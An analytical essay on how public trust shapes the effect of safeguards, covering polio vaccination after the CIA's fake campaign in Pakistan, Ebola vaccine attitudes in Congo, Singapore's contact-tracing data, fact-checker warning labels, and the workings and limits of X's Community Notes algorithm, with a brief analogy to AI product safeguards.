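A drop in vaccinators' visits to hostile districts does not seem to explain the estimate. In official records, the number of polio drives changed no differently in more Islamist districts than in less Islamist ones, and the estimate remained about 6 points after controlling for the drives. Most of the killings happened after the children in the main sample were born, and the survey did not cover the tribal areas, where the violence was worst.

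Parents' other choices also point to distrust. For each standard deviation by which a district was more Islamist, families became 6 points less likely to consult formal medical services when their children fell ill, and more likely to turn to spiritualists or homeopaths. The use of traditional birth attendants rose by 3.8 points. This displacement extended to services that had no part in the CIA's campaign. The fall in polio vaccination was also 2.8 points larger for girls than for boys. This fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise Muslim girls, and vaccinators had no obvious reason to skip girls.

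*Pakistan, Polio and the CIA*, in the London Review of Books, points to drone strikes instead, since strikes and polio cases rose and fell together between 2004 and 2012. But strikes peaked in 2010, and the vaccination records show a drop starting with children born around July 2011. Drone strikes may have added to the anger, since the drop was larger in districts where more people had heard of drones. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann treat that awareness as a sign of exposure to Taliban propaganda, but it could equally reflect resentment of the strikes.

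National case counts do not establish whether the disclosure increased polio. Pakistan had 198 cases in 2011, 58 in 2012, 72 in 2013 and 306 in 2014, so cases fell sharply in the first full year after the disclosure. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that, after the disclosure, districts had 0.83 more cases a year for each standard deviation of Islamist support, an increase of 93% over the average of 0.89. That estimate is weaker evidence than their vaccination result because it uses only four years of data and counts all of 2011 as after the disclosure.

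It is harder to separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. Vaccination fell most where people did not rely on mainstream media, even though those media had covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the news reduced vaccination mainly by spreading through preachers and word of mouth. However, the survey of media habits dates from 2013, and attitudes may have shifted by then.

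### The Ebola survey in Beni and Butembo

Vinck, Pham and colleagues surveyed 961 adults in Beni and Butembo in September 2018, a few weeks into an Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo (*Institutional trust and misinformation in the response to the 2018–19 Ebola outbreak*, 2019). Only 349 trusted local authorities to represent their interests, and 230 believed the outbreak was not real. People with little trust in institutions were less willing to accept an Ebola vaccine or seek formal health care.

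The pattern resembles Pakistan's, but the evidence is much weaker. Vinck and colleagues questioned people only once, so they could not observe trust falling or behaviour changing in response. War is an obvious alternative cause, because fighting can make people distrust the authorities and also keep them away from clinics. Pham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the violent conflict set this outbreak apart from others.

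The figures also vary with the sample and the question. *Knowledge and beliefs about Ebola virus in a conflict-affected area* surveyed the wider province of North Kivu and found that 85% of people were willing to be vaccinated, compared with 63% in the two towns. *Perceptions toward Ebola vaccination and correlates of vaccine uptake* later found that most adults in three badly affected health zones had taken the vaccine, although nearly a third had not wanted it when it first became available. People's views of a safeguard early in a crisis may not reliably predict what they do later.

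Interviews in *Perceptions of factors influencing Ebola vaccine acceptance* suggest that in Congo, long consent forms and months of follow-up, meant to protect recipients, led some people to conclude that nobody had properly tested the vaccine. This finding has no counterpart in Pakistan.

### Why a true accusation made false ones believable

Between June and August 2011, news of the CIA's fake vaccination campaign changed the evidence Pakistanis had about the people offering the polio vaccine, though the vaccine itself stayed the same. The news affected some people more than others.

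For example, suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that the local preacher has inside knowledge of vaccination campaigns. She thinks his claim that the campaigns hide spies is 90% likely to be true if he has inside knowledge and 10% likely if he doesn't. When newspapers confirm the claim, the chance that he has inside knowledge rises to 50%. If she also thinks a sterilisation plot is 40% likely if he has inside knowledge and 1% likely if he doesn't, her belief in the plot rises from about 5% to about 20%, although the newspapers reported nothing about sterilisation.

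A second parent initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the preacher knows anything. The same news moves her belief in the plot from 1.0% to 1.3%. Both parents have read the same true report, but only the first is likely to turn the vaccinator away. Baseline trust determines how much damage a scandal does, which fits the finding that the figures barely changed in districts with little Islamist support.

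Parents who distrusted the vaccination campaigns were partly right, since one campaign had served as cover for spies. But they were wrong to extend their suspicion of the people running the campaigns to the vaccine, which worked. A credible ban on using the campaigns for espionage would have addressed the justified suspicion, while asking parents to trust more would not. In April 2013 the Taliban said they would support polio drives if they had a guarantee against spying, though attacks continued afterwards.

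### What carries over to AI safeguards

Parents cannot easily tell from experience whether a vaccine works, because a healthy child might have stayed healthy anyway. Similarly, users of an AI product cannot see whether a filter that scans their messages for signs of self-harm protects anyone, or who else reads the messages it flags. They have to judge the filter by its operator, so evidence of a hidden use could discredit it even if it works. The closest current parallel to the Pakistani case is the fear that chatbot conversations reach the police.

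The damage is also likely to spread. A hepatitis campaign in one city set back polio, measles and diphtheria vaccination elsewhere, and a charity with almost no connection to the campaign lost its foreign staff. If one AI company used a safety log for another purpose, users might also doubt the logs of companies that had never done this.

Singapore had a similar problem with digital data. Its government promised to use contact data from TraceTogether, a phone app and token, only against COVID-19. In January 2021 it disclosed that police had used the data in a murder investigation. *Countries vowed to restrict use of COVID-19 data* (Tarabay, 2021) reports that ministers apologised but then proposed a law to keep police access for seven kinds of serious crime.

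*Public Perception of the Use of Digital Contact-Tracing Tools* (Huang, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 4,097 people at a Singapore hospital between July 2020 and February 2021. Respondents' comments about the technology were most negative in January 2021, yet by mid-February more than 90% of older adults and over 80% of younger ones were using it. The government had required it for entry to shops, restaurants and other public places. Trust in the government may also have helped. One woman interviewed for *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community* did not see why the app should track her location but installed it because she trusted the government.

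Compulsion can keep usage up while protection falls. Tarabay quotes a lawyer who had heard from many people that they might switch the device on only when they went out. They would still count as users, but the system would miss some of their contacts.

Many AI safeguards resemble Singapore's system more than Pakistan's vaccine, because they are built into a product and users cannot decline them one by one. A distrustful user has to leave the product or use it more guardedly, hiding facts that the safeguard needs. Leaving is easier than refusing the vaccine was, because users can switch to many rival chatbots, while parents in Pakistan had no other way to protect a child against polio. The harm to others will often be smaller, since an unvaccinated child can infect the neighbours, while someone who hides a health problem from a chatbot mostly risks their own health. This is not true of safeguards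 against attacks on other people.

The Taliban's role is the least certain part of the analogy. They were an armed movement with preachers, radio stations and years of experience attacking vaccines, and AI safeguards face no equivalent. Politicians, rival companies and online influencers could still use a scandal to attack AI safeguards, probably with weaker effects.

The study does not compare vaccination with alternatives, so it does not show that a different safeguard would have become the better choice as trust fell. It does give a reason to prefer safeguards that are hard to repurpose when the options work about equally well. Singapore's promise about police access lasted less than a year. Its rule of deleting contact data after 25 days protected people better, because police cannot search records that no longer exist.

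## Fact-checkers' warning labels and people who distrust fact-checkers

Fact-checkers' warning labels make Americans who distrust fact-checkers less likely to believe or share a false post, although the labels influence them less than they influence other people. In Pakistan, by contrast, news of the CIA's campaign led some distrustful parents to refuse a vaccine that worked. Most of the evidence on labels comes from randomised experiments, which establish cause and effect more firmly than a comparison of districts can. These experiments tested labels on social media and did not single out content made by AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI.

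### How a label works

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays independent organisations in many countries to check posts. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, describes the process. Fact-checkers look for false claims that are spreading and could matter. If they rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta attaches a notice and tells the person who posted it. Meta may also show the post to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advert. Opinions and politicians' speech are exempt, and people can appeal against a rating.

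Demotion (showing a post to fewer people) works whatever readers think of fact-checkers, unlike a warning label. Experiments on labels leave demotion out, so they test the part of the programme that distrust is most likely to weaken.

Meta also warns people who are about to share a post that fact-checkers have rated false. *Fact-checking works*, by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation in Meta's programme, cites Meta's own figure that at least 53% of European users who saw this warning decided not to share. Some of them would probably have changed their minds anyway, so the warning's real effect is smaller.

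### The backfire effect

In the United States, conservatives see and share more misinformation than other people, and they trust fact-checkers less. Warning labels therefore have to work on the people who seem least likely to heed them. Some of them might take a label as a reason to believe the claim.

An early experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler seemed to confirm this fear. In 2005, they tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, and conservatives came to believe it more strongly. According to *Processing political misinformation*, the same correction worked on conservatives in 2006. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, which would mean that corrections backfire only on subjects central to a person's politics. The two experiments in *Processing political misinformation*,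 which used statements by Donald Trump, found no backfire among his supporters or anyone else.

Other researchers worried that a correction could backfire by repeating the myth, since familiar claims feel true. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, the only clear demonstration was an unpublished study of a flyer that set flu vaccine myths beside the facts. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. A 2017 experiment also reported that vaccine corrections backfired, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation* could not reproduce the result.

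That replication measured each belief with several questions, while the original used only one. Answers to a single question fluctuate, so a small group can appear to move the wrong way by chance. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* repeats another suspicion from the misinformation literature, that participants often guess a study's purpose and answer accordingly.

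### Martel and Rand's experiments

Cameron Martel and David Rand of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether warning labels work on people who distrust fact-checkers (summarised in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work*, 2024). They first asked 1,000 people eight questions, such as how often they could trust professional fact-checkers to check the news fairly. A score based on their answers predicted whether people would choose to see warning labels in a later task.

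Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, whether the fact-checkers leaned left or right. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that Republicans who knew more about how journalists produce news, or who did better on a reasoning test, trusted them even less. Among Democrats, these traits made no difference. Teaching Republicans more about the news might therefore do little to raise their trust in fact-checkers.

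Martel and Rand then ran 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Each participant saw 12 to 36 true and false headlines, balanced between pro-Democrat and pro-Republican stories. The experiments randomly assigned participants to see either warning labels like Facebook's on most of the false headlines or no labels. In ten experiments, participants rated how accurate each headline was, and in eleven they said how likely they were to share it. Sixteen of the experiments ran across eight recruitment platforms, so the results do not depend on one platform's participants.

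| Participants | Fall in belief in labelled headlines | Fall in willingness to share them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Low trust in fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 40% of people would believe a headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction would lower that to 29%, and a 12.9% reduction would lower it to 35%.

Warning labels had a weaker effect on people who distrust fact-checkers, but they didn't backfire on average. Distrustful people who saw labels believed fewer falsehoods than equally distrustful people who didn't see them, and the labels worked even among the quarter of participants with the least trust in fact-checkers. Because the experiments measured group averages, the labels may still have increased belief in falsehoods for a few people while reducing it for more.

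Distrust weakened the labels' effect on belief more than their effect on sharing. In the low-trust group, the reduction in belief was about 47% of the average reduction, while the reduction in sharing was 68% of the average. *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, in Martel's thesis, reported an earlier analysis of 15,983 participants that found no evidence that trust changed the effect on sharing.

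Even so, labels may not be the best choice where distrust is common. If they cut belief in false posts by 30% among people who trust fact-checkers (an invented figure) and by 12.9% among everyone else, a measure that cut belief by 20% regardless of trust would do better wherever people who trust fact-checkers accounted for less than about 42% of the views of those posts.

### Why distrustful people respond

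Martel and Rand offer five explanations for why people who say they distrust fact-checkers still respond to their warning labels. The simplest is that people can accept that one headline is false without changing their general opinion of fact-checkers. Another is that some Republicans express distrust because their party's leaders do, but don't feel it strongly. If so, predictions based on surveys will overestimate how much distrust weakens labels.

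People may also trust fact-checkers' skill but object to which claims they choose to check. Bias in that choice doesn't make the verdicts wrong, so a label can still be evidence that a claim is false. For example, a Republican might think that fact-checkers label 40% of false Republican claims but only 5% of false Democratic ones, and that they wrongly label 4% of true Republican claims. She would have good reason to call them unfair, but if she thought a Republican claim was equally likely to be true or false before seeing a label, the label should still lower her estimate of the chance that it's true from 50% to 9%.

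The other two explanations do not require trust in fact-checkers. A label may prompt people to look harder at a headline and notice its flaws for themselves, or they may fear that sharing a labelled story will damage their reputation. Concern for reputation could explain why distrust matters less for sharing than for belief, since other people can see only what someone shares. If so, labels would be less useful in private groups where everyone distrusts fact-checkers, because nobody there would think worse of someone for sharing a labelled story.

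The experiments took place in online surveys, where people read each headline because they had agreed to take part. On a real feed, they could scroll past the label or move to a platform without labels. People who deeply distrust universities may also avoid academic surveys, so even the low-trust group may be more receptive than the most distrustful users. The experiments also recorded only what participants said they would share, but there is encouraging evidence from actual behaviour. According to Maldita.es, research led by the economist Julia Cagé and published in December 2025 found that people were twice as likely to delete a post once fact-checkers had rated it false, and less likely to spread disinformation later.

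### Whose name is on the label

If distrust weakens fact-checkers' labels, a platform might attribute its warnings to another source. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, compared warnings from different sources in May 2023 with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter (now X). Participants scrolled through eight posts, half of them false. Depending on the group, the false posts carried a warning from fact-checkers, the platform, other users or an AI tool, or no warning.

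All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. Warnings from fact-checkers, the platform and other users had less effect on people who distrusted news organisations than on people who trusted those organisations, which matches Martel and Rand's result. The distrustful group responded significantly more to the AI warning than to any of the others. Among people who trusted news organisations, the AI warning was no more effective than the others.

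This is unusually direct evidence on whether trust changes the best choice of safeguard. It suggests that AI labels work best when trust is low, and that the source of a label matters little when trust is high. If so, a platform could use AI labels for everyone without finding out who distrusts the news.

But all the warnings in Horne's experiment were correct, because he took the false posts from stories that professional fact-checkers had already examined. A real AI tool would make mistakes, and people who noticed them might stop heeding it. A platform could avoid this by presenting human verdicts as a machine's, but that would be a deception much like the one in Abbottabad, and if it were exposed, people might stop trusting honest labels too. Horne's sample was younger, more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole. Two earlier studies that he cites also found that people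 trusted or heeded fact-checkers more than machines.

### Tests in other countries

Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) reports that 22 fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while exposure to the falsehoods raised them by less than 0.07. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later, and they varied little between countries. Wood told IET, an engineering institution, that when his team began such work about five years earlier, the consensus was that corrections made matters worse. Porter and Wood found no sign of this in any of the four countries.

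The British fact-checker Full Fact initiated the study, according to the GW Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics' *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation*. Full Fact had an interest in a result that favored fact-checking. The polling companies Ipsos MORI and YouGov collected the data.

Porter, Velez and Wood (2023), in *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, found smaller effects. They surveyed 10,600 people in the summer of 2021 in countries with high vaccine scepticism, including France, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria. Corrections improved accuracy by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's range, compared with 15% in the earlier study. Two weeks later 39% of the improvement remained, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Corrections did not backfire in any country, but they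 had the least effect on the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines. Porter and colleagues detected no change in people's willingness to get vaccinated, although their study was too small to rule out a modest one.

A Chinese experiment described in *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?* is less informative because its two groups were not comparable at the start. The share of young people who disbelieved one false story rose from 43.1% to 65.4% after they read a fact-check, and it hardly changed in the control group. But only 18.7% of the control group had disbelieved the story at the start.

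None of these trials shows that fact-checks work less well in low-trust countries, but they could easily have missed such a difference. If labels cut belief by the invented 30% among people who trust fact-checkers and by Martel and Rand's 12.9% among people who distrust them, they would cut it by 21% overall in a country where half of people trust fact-checkers and by 18% where 30% do. Differences in language, topic and sample would hide a gap of three points. Distrust can therefore weaken labels considerably for individuals without producing a visible pattern between countries.

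The foreign trials also tested whole fact-checks, which explain why a claim is false. Readers can judge an explanation for themselves, but with a bare label they have to take the fact-checker's word. Labels may therefore depend more on trust than these trials suggest, and it is still unknown whether they work in countries where few people trust fact-checkers.

### Falsehoods without a label

Labels can also affect the posts that don't carry them. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats* summarises the reasoning behind one such side effect, which the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect. A headline may lack a label because nobody has checked it, or because someone checked it and found it true. Readers who assume the second will find unlabelled falsehoods more believable, as Pennycook's team found in experiments.

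The size of the implied truth effect should depend on how many falsehoods readers think fact-checkers catch. Suppose half of all headlines are false and fact-checkers never label a true one. If they catch a fifth of the false headlines, an unlabelled headline is 56% likely to be true. A reader who thinks they catch four fifths will put the chance at 83%, which is much too high. Someone who thinks labels are meaningless will infer nothing from a missing one. By this arithmetic, the effect is a form of over-reliance and should be strongest among people who trust fact-checkers.

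Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of labels. If a fifth of false posts carry labels that cut belief by 27.6%, total belief in false posts falls by about 5.5%, assuming people would otherwise believe them all equally. A 7% rise in belief in the unlabelled false posts would cancel that reduction. Among distrustful people, labels cut belief by only 12.9%, so a rise of just over 3% would be enough, although these people are also less likely to draw conclusions from a missing label.

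The evidence that warning labels change how people judge unlabelled headlines is mixed. Maldita.es cites a 2020 study in the journal *Political Behavior* in which labels reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" did not change how accurate people thought unlabelled headlines were. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced false beliefs but also made people more doubtful of true information. A platform that measured only belief in labelled posts would miss any effect on belief in unlabelled posts, including greater doubt about true ones.

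### Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop working with fact-checkers in the United States. He said fact-checkers were "too politically biased and have destroyed more trust than they've created" (OPB, *Meta says it will end fact checking*, 2025). He also complained of censorship. PolitiFact, a partner in the programme, correctly replied that fact-checkers did not remove posts, but Meta did show some posts to fewer people because of the fact-checkers' ratings.

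Zuckerberg was right that many Americans distrust fact-checkers, but the distrust is milder than his remark implies. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, participants rated their trust in particular fact-checks from 0 to 1. Biden supporters averaged 0.64 and Trump supporters 0.56, still above the midpoint. The claim that fact-checkers destroyed trust is harder to assess, because Martel and Rand measured trust but did not track whether it fell over years of labeling.

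Even if the claim is true, removing labels would not necessarily help the people who distrust them. In Martel and Rand's experiments, these people believed fewer falsehoods with labels than without. Ending the programme also ended the demotion of content based on fact-checkers' ratings, and that demotion had not depended on users' trust. The case for removal would be stronger if labels drove many users to platforms with fewer safeguards, but survey experiments cannot detect that.

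Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write and rate the corrections. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta told him it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. The notes may reach more posts while missing most of the falsehoods professionals choose to check.

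Meta's fact-checking programme continues outside the United States, though the Oversight Board cites media reports that Meta renewed the contracts for 2026 with less money. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company will end fact-checking there once it is confident that the notes work. For now, the public cannot see any notes and fact-checking continues unchanged, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*. On 10 September the Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). That article comes from AFP, which takes part in the fact-checking programme.

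Zuckerberg said fact-checkers had destroyed trust "especially in the U.S.", so his argument is a weaker reason to replace them elsewhere. Argentina is one of the 16 countries in the test, and fact-checks reduced false beliefs there in Porter and Wood's trial.

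## Community Notes and disagreement over institutions

X built Community Notes to correct misleading posts without asking readers to trust a fact-checker, a government agency or the company itself. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and X shows a note to the public only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a condition researchers call bridging. This approach seems to suit a public that has lost faith in authorities, and Meta adopted it after dropping its American fact-checkers. But people also disagree about whether to trust institutions, and X rarely publishes a note where that disagreement is strongest.

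X releases the code and ratings for Community Notes, so researchers can study it closely. Their findings concern social media posts, so they apply to AI safeguards only by analogy, except where X lets AI systems write notes.

### How the algorithm chooses notes

X piloted the programme in the United States in early 2021 as Birdwatch and later extended it worldwide. According to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules. New members can only rate notes, and they earn the right to write them by giving ratings that match the eventual verdicts.

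X does not ask volunteers about their politics. Its algorithm codes each rating as 1 (helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 0 (not helpful), then finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

The first term, *μ*, is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters call notes helpful. The rater intercept, *i*ᵤ, measures one rater's generosity, so approval from someone who approves of everything counts for little. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a single line, where raters who judge notes alike end up close together. The product of the two factors is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

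X decides whether to publish a note from its intercept alone, because a high average rating may come from one side. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, no rater is unusually generous, and left-wing raters have a factor of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Ninety left-wing raters give note A an average of 0.9, and ten right-wing raters give it an average of 0.1. Both sides give note B an average of 0.8. A has the higher overall average, 0.82 against 0.80. But the formula gives A a factor of −0.4 and an intercept of only 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1 for the right. B gets a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.40, X would publish only B.

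If no right-wing rater had looked at A, many combinations of intercept and factor would fit equally well. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the algorithm chooses among them by penalising large values, and that the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on factors (0.03). To reach 0.9, the intercept and the factor together must add 0.7 to the overall mean, and the combination with the smallest penalty is 0.12 from the intercept and 0.58 from the factor. The formula therefore attributes approval from one side mostly to shared views.

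X also requires a minimum number of ratings and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. It runs several variants of the model for particular topics and groups of users, but each variant uses a single line.

### Two raters who differ over institutions

Ruth and Sam are hypothetical raters who support the same right-wing party, so the model places both at +1. Ruth trusts health agencies and Sam does not, and they nearly always disagree about notes on vaccines. But both give a 1 to one note that corrects a false story about vaccine deaths by linking to a local hospital's records.

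Ruth and Sam agree about the note even though they differ in their trust in institutions, but the one-axis formula doesn't account for this. The product *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ is the same for both of them, so their agreement counts no more than agreement between two people who think alike about everything. If only people like them rate the note, its intercept is about 0.13 and X does not publish it. A second axis for trust, with Ruth at +1 and Sam at −1, would show that the note appeals to both. X still would not publish the note under its current rule, because nobody on the left has rated it.

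People on the left and right can also agree about a note that divides people by their views of institutions. Suppose Lena and Tom, who are both left-wing, rate two notes along with Ruth and Sam. One note cites the national health agency, and the other is too vague to help anyone much.

| Rater | Left–right position | Trust in institutions | Note citing the agency | Vague note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
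| Ruth | +1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sam | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lena | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tom | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

A one-axis model gives both notes an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0, and predicts a rating of 0.5 from everyone. A two-axis model reproduces all the ratings exactly by placing the agency note at 0.5 on the trust axis, so it distinguishes a note that half the raters value highly from one that nobody values much. But both notes still have an intercept of 0.3, so neither reaches the cut-off.

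### Evidence for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, looked for such an axis in X's data. They refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. To find out how many axes the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings and tried to predict them. The typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second axis clearly helped and the third hardly did. When they shuffled the ratings at random, a second axis did not improve the predictions.

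This four-way comparison used a later release of 55.7 million ratings, because X keeps only its newest data online and has since reduced how much it keeps there. A comparison of up to two axes on the original ratings gave a similar gain.

Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the extra axis just reflected a note's subject. They removed the notes they had classed as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position from notes on eight other topics. Those positions still predicted how people rated the COVID and Ukraine notes, and on both subjects the extra axis improved the predictions more than the first axis did.

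They interpret the first axis as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions. Notes on COVID and Ukraine are furthest from the center of the trust axis. Immigration, the most divisive topic on the left–right axis, is near the middle of the trust axis. Active raters form two camps on the left–right axis, but their positions vary gradually along the trust axis.

X is less likely to publish notes that divide raters on the trust axis. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that least divided left and right, and sorted them by distance from the neutral point of the trust axis. The table shows how many of these notes X published.

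| Minimum ratings per note | Published, fifth nearest the neutral point | Published, fifth furthest from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Part of the gap in the first row exists because notes that divide people by their trust in institutions attract fewer ratings, and X rarely publishes a note unless it has many. Among heavily rated notes, the gap is still about sixfold. Left–right disagreement is an even greater obstacle to publication. X published only 0.45% of heavily rated notes that divided people by left–right politics but not by trust.

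### What the second axis may mean

Andreou and Sirivianos inferred the trust label from the topics, without directly measuring any rater's trust. Their mostly English keywords assigned a topic to only 21% of notes. The test with COVID and Ukraine shows that some second viewpoint carries over between subjects, but the axis it recovered correlated equally with the left–right and trust axes (0.26 each). Among active raters, generosity and distance from the political centre explain 9.6% of the variation on the trust axis, and X's groupings by region and language explain 7.1%.

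Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, so the fall from 71.5% to 11.7% does not prove that X hides good notes. The note intercept falls from about 0.80 to 0.56 across the same groups, whether the model has one axis or two, so a two-axis model would not publish these notes under the present rule either. The comparison also ignores direction, so the outermost fifth can include notes favoured by people who distrust institutions as well as notes favoured by people who trust them. A looser rule might publish both a note that cites a health agency and a note that accuses the agency of lying.

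X could require agreement across both axes, but this would publish even fewer notes about vaccines than the present rule does. It could instead accept agreement across either axis, which would weaken the protection against one-sided notes that makes the system acceptable to sceptics. Andreou and Sirivianos leave the choice open.

### The influence of a few raters

Raters' agreement on a note can also collapse after X displays it. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their status and disappeared. Notes on health and politics were more likely to disappear. Once a note appeared, raters who shared its writer's views added support, while raters with opposing views marked it down. A reader who distrusts health agencies may therefore see a correction and later find it gone, which is unlikely to build confidence in the note or X.

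In Nudo and colleagues' data, about 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and the most active raters were more partisan than the rest. Simulations with X's code showed that removing a small fraction of very active raters could change which notes appeared.

Readers who rely on Community Notes therefore still have to trust an active minority of volunteers and the company that sets the formula. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) write in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for ideology. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality, which would make the system harder to manipulate. But readers would then have to accept X's judgement of whose opinion is worth more.

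### Results in 13 countries

Bridging may require different kinds of agreement in different countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the algorithm's single axis with politics in 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, Germany and Mexico. They placed X users on a political map based on which members of parliament they followed, then used a survey of experts on political parties to measure two directions on the map, left versus right and hostility to elites and institutions.

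In all 13 countries, the algorithm's axis matched the main political divide. A user's position on that divide predicted which side of the axis the notes on their posts fell on, with an average score of 0.81 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In Japan and Brazil, the axis reflected attitudes to elites and institutions as well as left and right. A Brazilian note may therefore need support from both people who trust institutions and people who don't, while an American note mainly needs support from people in both parties. This also fits Andreou and Sirivianos's interpretation, since a single axis would have to mix the two divides wherever they overlap.

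X published 11.97% of the notes arguing that a post was misleading and rejected 2.81% as unhelpful. The other 85.22% never received enough ratings from people with different views for a decision either way. Notes about elections did worse than others in all four elections that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
| --- | --- | --- |
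| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X published 39% of notes about scams and impersonation, since people of all political views dislike fraud. The election figures do not show how many of the unpublished notes were accurate, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not compare publication rates with countries' levels of institutional trust. Their results do show that a correct note can go unpublished because its subject is divisive. In an election, this could happen to a note defending an accurate official count against a false claim of fraud.

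### Small languages and missing raters

In small languages, the main problem is a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes into ten language groups by their characters and accents, a rough method that put much of the Spanish material in the Portuguese group. They then estimated what each group's publication rate would be if its notes had the same spread of ratings as notes worldwide. The table gives some of the results.

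| Language group | Notes | Median ratings per note | Published | Published, adjusted for number of ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notes | 2,334,630 | 37 | 10.85% | 10.85% |
| Japanese | 180,687 | 43 | 14.70% | 13.45% |
| Arabic | 12,652 | 18 | 12.24% | 18.41% |
| Hindi | 2,540 | 31 | 8.39% | 9.29% |
| Greek | 1,921 | 19 | 7.76% | 11.68% |
| Korean | 916 | 15 | 14.19% | 22.83% |

Only Hindi stays below the worldwide rate after the adjustment. However, the adjusted figures may be too high for some languages. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings increase sharply once a note appears, so a high number of ratings is partly a result of publication.

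Greek notes are an unusual test of how disagreement over institutions affects publication. On average, they divided raters less than other notes on the left–right axis (0.28 against 0.39) but more on the trust axis (0.46 against 0.31). Their adjusted publication rate was still no lower than the worldwide rate. For Greek notes, the number of raters seems to affect publication more than what the raters disagree about does.

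Andreou and Sirivianos recommend recruiting raters in small languages and perhaps translating notes so that more people can rate them. They advise against lowering the bar for publication, because a coordinated group could easily capture a small pool of raters. Where there are too few raters, they recommend fact-checking that does not depend on bridging.

### Whether people trust the crowd or the explanation

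Community Notes differ from fact-checkers' warning labels in that ordinary users write them and they explain why a post is misleading. de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, analysed a year of X's data for ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. They conclude that people across the political spectrum trust the notes, apparently because of their open, collaborative design and their explanations.

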